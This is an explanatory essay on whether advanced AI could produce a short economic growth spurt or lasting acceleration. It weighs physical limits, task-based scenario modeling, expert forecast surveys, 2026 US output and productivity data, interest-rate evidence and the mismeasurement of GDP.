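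The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that people's wants would keep up with growth. A day has only 24 hours, and someone who owns a hundred cars can still drive only one at a time. Longer lives would give people more time to consume, but that too would be a one-time gain.

Delays limit how fast an economy grows more than how large it can become. If each generation of technology took ten years to test and build and made people ten times richer, growth would average 26% a year for as long as new generations kept coming. Slow experiments could therefore prevent growth from accelerating or make a spurt gentler, but they would not bring growth back down to 3%.

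Building more of today's equipment may not take very long. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* estimates that a fully automated economy could copy itself fast enough to double its physical output about once a year. The estimate is based on the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. Because the tables describe existing industries, the estimate is better evidence about how fast existing kinds of equipment could be built than about how fast new kinds could be invented.

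### How soon each limit would bind

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the physical limits to growth. Cities and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, which leaves room for a 67-fold expansion. In one passage they say energy use could grow about 1,000-fold, and in another about 10,000-fold. The second figure is closer, because the Earth receives about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight and people use about 20.

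Waste heat could become a problem much earlier. If people used 100 times as much energy as today and got it from nuclear power, the heat would warm the planet about as much as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. Solar panels would add less, because the ground would have absorbed much of that sunlight anyway.

The limits on computation are more distant. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that computers on Earth could in principle run 10^17 virtual workers, more than 10 million times the world's population.

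The table shows when the economy would reach each limit if its use of the resource grew in step with output.

| Limit | Room for growth | At 30% growth a year | If output doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitable land | 67 times | 16 years | 6 years |
| Waste heat from nuclear power | about 100 times | 18 years | 7 years |
| Sunlight | about 10,000 times | 35 years | 13 years |
| Computation | about 10 million times | 61 years | 23 years |

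Better technology would make these dates later by getting more output from each square kilometer and each unit of energy. Protecting farms and forests would make the first date earlier. Erdil and Besiroglu think scarce inputs are unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they concede that the acceleration "might be short" and might stop before growth reached 30%.

Tasks that always need people would end a spurt much sooner. Suppose AI has just taken over 95% of tasks, the amount of work machines do doubles every year, and nobody changes jobs. At an elasticity of 0.5, growth stays above 30% for about five years and falls below 3% in the ninth year, when output is 19 times its old level. At 0.3, growth stays above 30% for about two years and falls below 3% in the fourth. Growth would last longer if displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks. They do so in the capped version of Davidson's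 model, where a 95% ceiling allowed 47 years of double-digit growth. An essential material with no good substitute could stop growth about as early as human-only tasks could.

If neither human tasks nor materials held the economy back, growth could continue until it reached the limits in the table. At 30% a year, that would take 16 years if the economy didn't use land more efficiently. So even full automation could produce a boom short enough to count as a growth spurt, though it would leave the world economy almost 70 times its present size.

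## What forecasts and present data indicate

In September 2026 Anthropic, which sells AI, published the model mentioned earlier in which US growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Korinek and colleagues wrote it for the company's research institute and assigned no probabilities to its three scenarios.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The model is task-based, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. In the model, AI can affect only cognitive work (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employs 62% of workers. Each scenario makes assumptions about how much work AI can affect, how much of that work people use it for, and how much it raises productivity when they do.

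| By the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
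| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Without AI, the economy would grow by 2% a year. The modest scenario adds less than half a percentage point to that rate. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work.

The gain in total factor productivity (TFP) is approximately the share of work done with AI, times the logarithm of the productivity gain, times labor's 60% share of income. In the substantial scenario, this is 0.12 × 0.45 × 0.6, or about 3%. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also add machines to do the automated work.

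In the extreme scenario, TFP is only 13% higher than without AI, and most of the remaining rise in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger. The model starts with capital worth about 3.5 years of output, so the extra capital is worth almost two years' output. Building it between mid-2026 and the start of 2030 would take more than half of GDP every year, on top of ordinary investment. Falling chip prices would lower the cost, but the model doesn't separate chips from other capital. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would supply. They justify this by pointing out that investors around the world can finance computing hardware and that companies can build it in a year or two. When they make capital harder to add, the extreme gain in GDP falls from 32% to 21%.

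Korinek and colleagues end their projections at 2030, largely because their model does not include robots. Research adds very little by then, with the stock of ideas only 0.6% larger than it would otherwise have been, even in the extreme scenario. In this model, a one-time increase in research effort raises the level of ideas but not their long-run growth rate, and new ideas don't lead to further automation, so growth cannot become self-reinforcing. Korinek and colleagues describe their estimate of the research effect as a likely lower bound.

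If the extreme scenario's curves continued past 2030 and displaced workers found new jobs at once, the same equations would produce a growth spurt. Growth would peak at more than 20% around 2031 and fall below 10% by 2035, because AI would have taken over nearly all cognitive work. The spurt ends because of what the model leaves out, so the result is not evidence that a real boom would end then.

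### Forecasts of growth

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) collects 14 estimates, published between 2023 and 2025, of how much AI would add to annual growth. Twelve are below 3 percentage points. The other two are 18 points, from Korinek and Suh's simulation of full automation within 20 years, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE model. No estimate falls between 3 and 18 points, where many of the possible growth spurts lie. Anthropic's substantial and extreme scenarios, which add about 3 and 13 points, partly fill this gap.

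A model's output can also differ from what its builders believe. Cunningham quotes Erdil, who worked on GATE, as doubting that US growth will average 30% a year in the coming decade and expecting growth that fast to come later.

The largest recent survey of expert opinion, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered economists, AI specialists, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions). The median forecast in every group was US growth of 2.5% a year. Government and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

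Karger and colleagues also asked about a scenario of rapid AI progress, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can work in any home or factory. The 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Even in that scenario, their median forecast was growth of 3.5% a year. Their 80% range for 2050 ran from 1% to 7%.

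So the economists considered far more capable AI than Anthropic's extreme scenario assumes, yet predicted less than a quarter of the growth. The survey scenario describes what AI can do, and respondents had to judge how much firms would use it. Many expected long delays in adoption, and some also thought growth would suffer as people left the workforce. Karger and colleagues find that experts disagree about the long-run economy mainly because they disagree about what highly capable AI would do to it, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Better forecasts of AI progress would therefore leave much of the dispute unsettled.

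The wording of the question matters too. In August 2026, Anthropic's researchers asked 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save, then used their model to estimate growth from the answers. The median result was growth of 5.3% in 2030, more than twice what the public in the other survey predicted directly. The surveys were at least six months apart, which may explain part of the difference. It may also be that people who expect capable AI don't work out what it would mean for GDP, or that the model overestimates how readily AI's capabilities would raise output.

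In a November 2026 conversation hosted by Patel (2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*), Erdil gave a 10% to 20% chance that AI research would accelerate explosively on existing computing hardware within three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. Erdil's latest median date for full automation is 2040. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* reports that, in an earlier podcast, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy. Full automation and economic transformation are different milestones, but the expected wait appears to have shortened considerably.

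### Which forecasts would count a spurt

Older forecasts of explosive growth are hard to compare with these because they are conditional on advanced AI and define the event differently. In a 2023 debate, Besiroglu gave a 65% chance of sustained explosive growth, and Clancy gave 10% to 20%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%. The table shows how a spurt in which output quadrupled within five years and growth then returned to normal would be classified under each forecast.

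| Forecast | Event or quantity | Would the spurt count? |
|---|---|---|
| Besiroglu 65%, Clancy 10–20% | Growth at least ten times the past average for a decade or more, given AI that can do most or all human tasks | No, because it is too short |
| Erdil and Besiroglu, about 50% | World output above 130% of its previous maximum in some year before 2100, given AI that can broadly replace workers | Yes |
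| Karger and colleagues, 2.5% | US growth in 2030 and in 2050 | Only if it was under way at one of those dates |
| Erdil, 2040 | Full automation | The forecast is not about output |

None of these forecasts distinguishes a spurt from growth that keeps accelerating. Besiroglu's 65% includes a boom that ends after 12 years. An economist who expected output to quadruple in the late 2030s could still have told Karger and colleagues that growth would be 2.5% in 2050. The low forecasts for 2050 are therefore good evidence that economists don't expect lasting acceleration, but weaker evidence that they rule out a spurt.

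One of the forecasts in Cunningham's collection does separate a temporary boost to growth from a permanent one. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek projected that AI would make the economy 18% more productive over ten years and also permanently add one percentage point to growth. Together, the two effects would add almost 3 points a year in the first decade. After that, only the one point would remain. Forecasters could separate the effects of a larger boom in the same way by estimating how fast the economy would be growing ten years after it first doubled within five years.

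### US growth and productivity in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the official figures. Output rose by about 1.1% in the quarter, and the annual rate is what growth would be if that pace continued for a year. These rates vary widely. Growth was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% in the fourth, according to Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026).

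AI contributed to US growth in the third quarter mainly through company spending on it. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported BEA's first estimate that investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% and investment in software at 9.6%. Building a data center adds to GDP even if no one ever does useful work with it.

AI investment adds less to GDP than the amount spent when some of the equipment is imported. If a company buys $10 billion of servers and $8 billion of that pays for imported parts, GDP rises by only $2 billion. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) notes that imports of chips and similar goods held back growth in the third quarter, and that data centers were crowding out home building.

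Data center construction adds to growth only while spending on it is rising. If spending doubles and then stays at its new level, it stops adding to growth even though construction continues. Heather Long, chief economist at Navy Federal Credit Union, expects AI investment to slow in 2027, according to Kansas Press Association's *US economy heats up on AI investment, consumer spending* (2026). Chinn (2026), in *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, reports an estimate of 2.9% for the fourth quarter.

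Gains from using AI should appear in output per hour worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. During the computer boom of 1995 to 2004, output per hour grew by about 3% a year. The 2.1% figure doesn't separate the effect of AI from other causes, since output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment of any kind or when firms are unusually busy.

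There is no sign of a spurt in these numbers, but there probably wouldn't be yet even if one were coming. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of work and that people used it for a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. By their formula, this would have raised total factor productivity by 0.3% or 0.4% in total since 2024, which is too small an effect to detect in national statistics.

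Anton Korinek told Axios that the next year or two would show how fast AI's abilities and use were growing (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*). The same formula gives a rough test for 2027. AI would add about 0.1 percentage points to TFP growth that year in the modest scenario, 0.5 in the substantial one and 2 in the extreme one. Productivity growth often changes by a percentage point or more from one year to the next for other reasons, so only the extreme scenario would likely stand out. A recession or financial crisis, neither of which the model includes, could hide even a 2-point gain.

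### Long-term interest rates

Investors have money at stake, so bond prices might reveal what they expect. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, would be much higher if markets expected AI to transform the economy within the next few decades. People who expect to be far richer have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. The standard formula is

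r = δ + γ · g

where r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, δ measures people's impatience, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If γ is 1, one more point of expected growth raises the interest rate by one point.

In 2025 the US government paid about 2.5% above inflation on 30-year bonds. If investors had been certain that AI would quadruple consumption within those 30 years, that alone would have added 4.6 percentage points to the rate, assuming γ is 1. Investors as a group were evidently not confident of a large spurt.

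Investors may still have thought a spurt possible. A bond pays the same with or without one, and its price reflects what the money would be worth to its owner in each case. A 10% chance of a fourfold gain raises the 30-year rate by only 0.26 percentage points. Even a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain raises it by just 0.35 points, because extra money can't be worth less than zero to its owner, however rich. Effects this small can't be distinguished from those of other things that move interest rates, such as government borrowing and an aging population. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors aren't confident of a spurt, but almost no evidence about whether they share Clancy's estimate of 10% to 20%.

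A 30-year rate also averages over the whole period, so it can't show when the growth would happen or whether it would last. Comparing bonds of different lengths could show both. If investors expected a spurt between 2032 and 2037, the rates implied for lending in those years would be high and the rates for later years would be normal. If they expected lasting acceleration, the implied rates would keep rising.

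There are other reasons to be careful with this evidence. The formula describes average consumption, but a worker who expects AI to take their job would save more, which pushes rates down. Investors may not have thought about AI when buying 30-year bonds, and anyone who bets against them might wait decades to profit. A boom in data center construction could raise rates by itself, as companies compete to borrow. Korinek and colleagues admit that their model lacks the link between growth and saving. In their extreme scenario, the return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, and they say adding the link could raise that return substantially.

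Finally, extra money keeps its value if there are new things to buy with it. People who expected AI to produce a treatment that slowed aging might save more to afford it, even if they also expected to be much richer.

### How GDP could miss a spurt

New products cause a larger problem for growth statistics. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth by averaging the growth in the quantity of each product, weighted by how much people spend on it. When AI makes a product very cheap, the Baumol effect usually shrinks its weight. The smaller weight is correct as long as the range of products stays the same, because if accounting becomes nearly free, twice as much of it makes people only slightly better off.

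Trammell argues that measured growth can be misleading when AI brings a rapid flow of new products. Suppose the price of everything people bought ten years ago now halves every year, but people spend nine-tenths of their money on recent inventions that have not yet become cheaper. The old products have a weight of one-tenth, so if total spending stays the same, measured growth is only about 7%. If newer inventions keep replacing the recent ones before their prices fall, measured growth could stay near 7%, even though the economy could double its output of the old products every year.

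Official growth statistics would largely miss what people gained from the inventions. A drug that cured dementia would have no price in the year before it existed, so statisticians would have nothing to compare its first price with. Growth figures would include the drug's later price cuts but not the benefit of being able to buy it at all. If this argument is right, measured growth might never reach the 30% threshold for explosive growth, even in a spurt that transformed people's lives.

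GDP can also miss gains from cheap versions of existing services. If someone who would have paid a lawyer $300 for advice gets equally good advice from a chatbot for $1, spending falls by $299. Real GDP should not fall, because the person received the same service. But statisticians usually treat a new kind of supplier as selling a different product, so they may record a fall anyway. If the chatbot is free and the person uses it at home, GDP leaves out most of the benefit.

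Most of the forecasts in Cunningham's collection do not cover benefits to consumers beyond what they pay, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model explicitly leaves out new products and improvements in quality. Some respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute survey who expected high growth doubted that US GDP would remain a relevant measure in a radically changed world.

Mismeasurement is a poor explanation for the ordinary growth of 2026. Philippe Aghion and colleagues estimated that US statistics missed about half a percentage point of growth a year between 1983 and 2013 because new products replaced old ones. The error would have to be many times larger to hide growth of 10% or more. Growth that fast would probably still show in things people can count without using prices, such as electricity generated, homes built, robots in use and years of healthy life.
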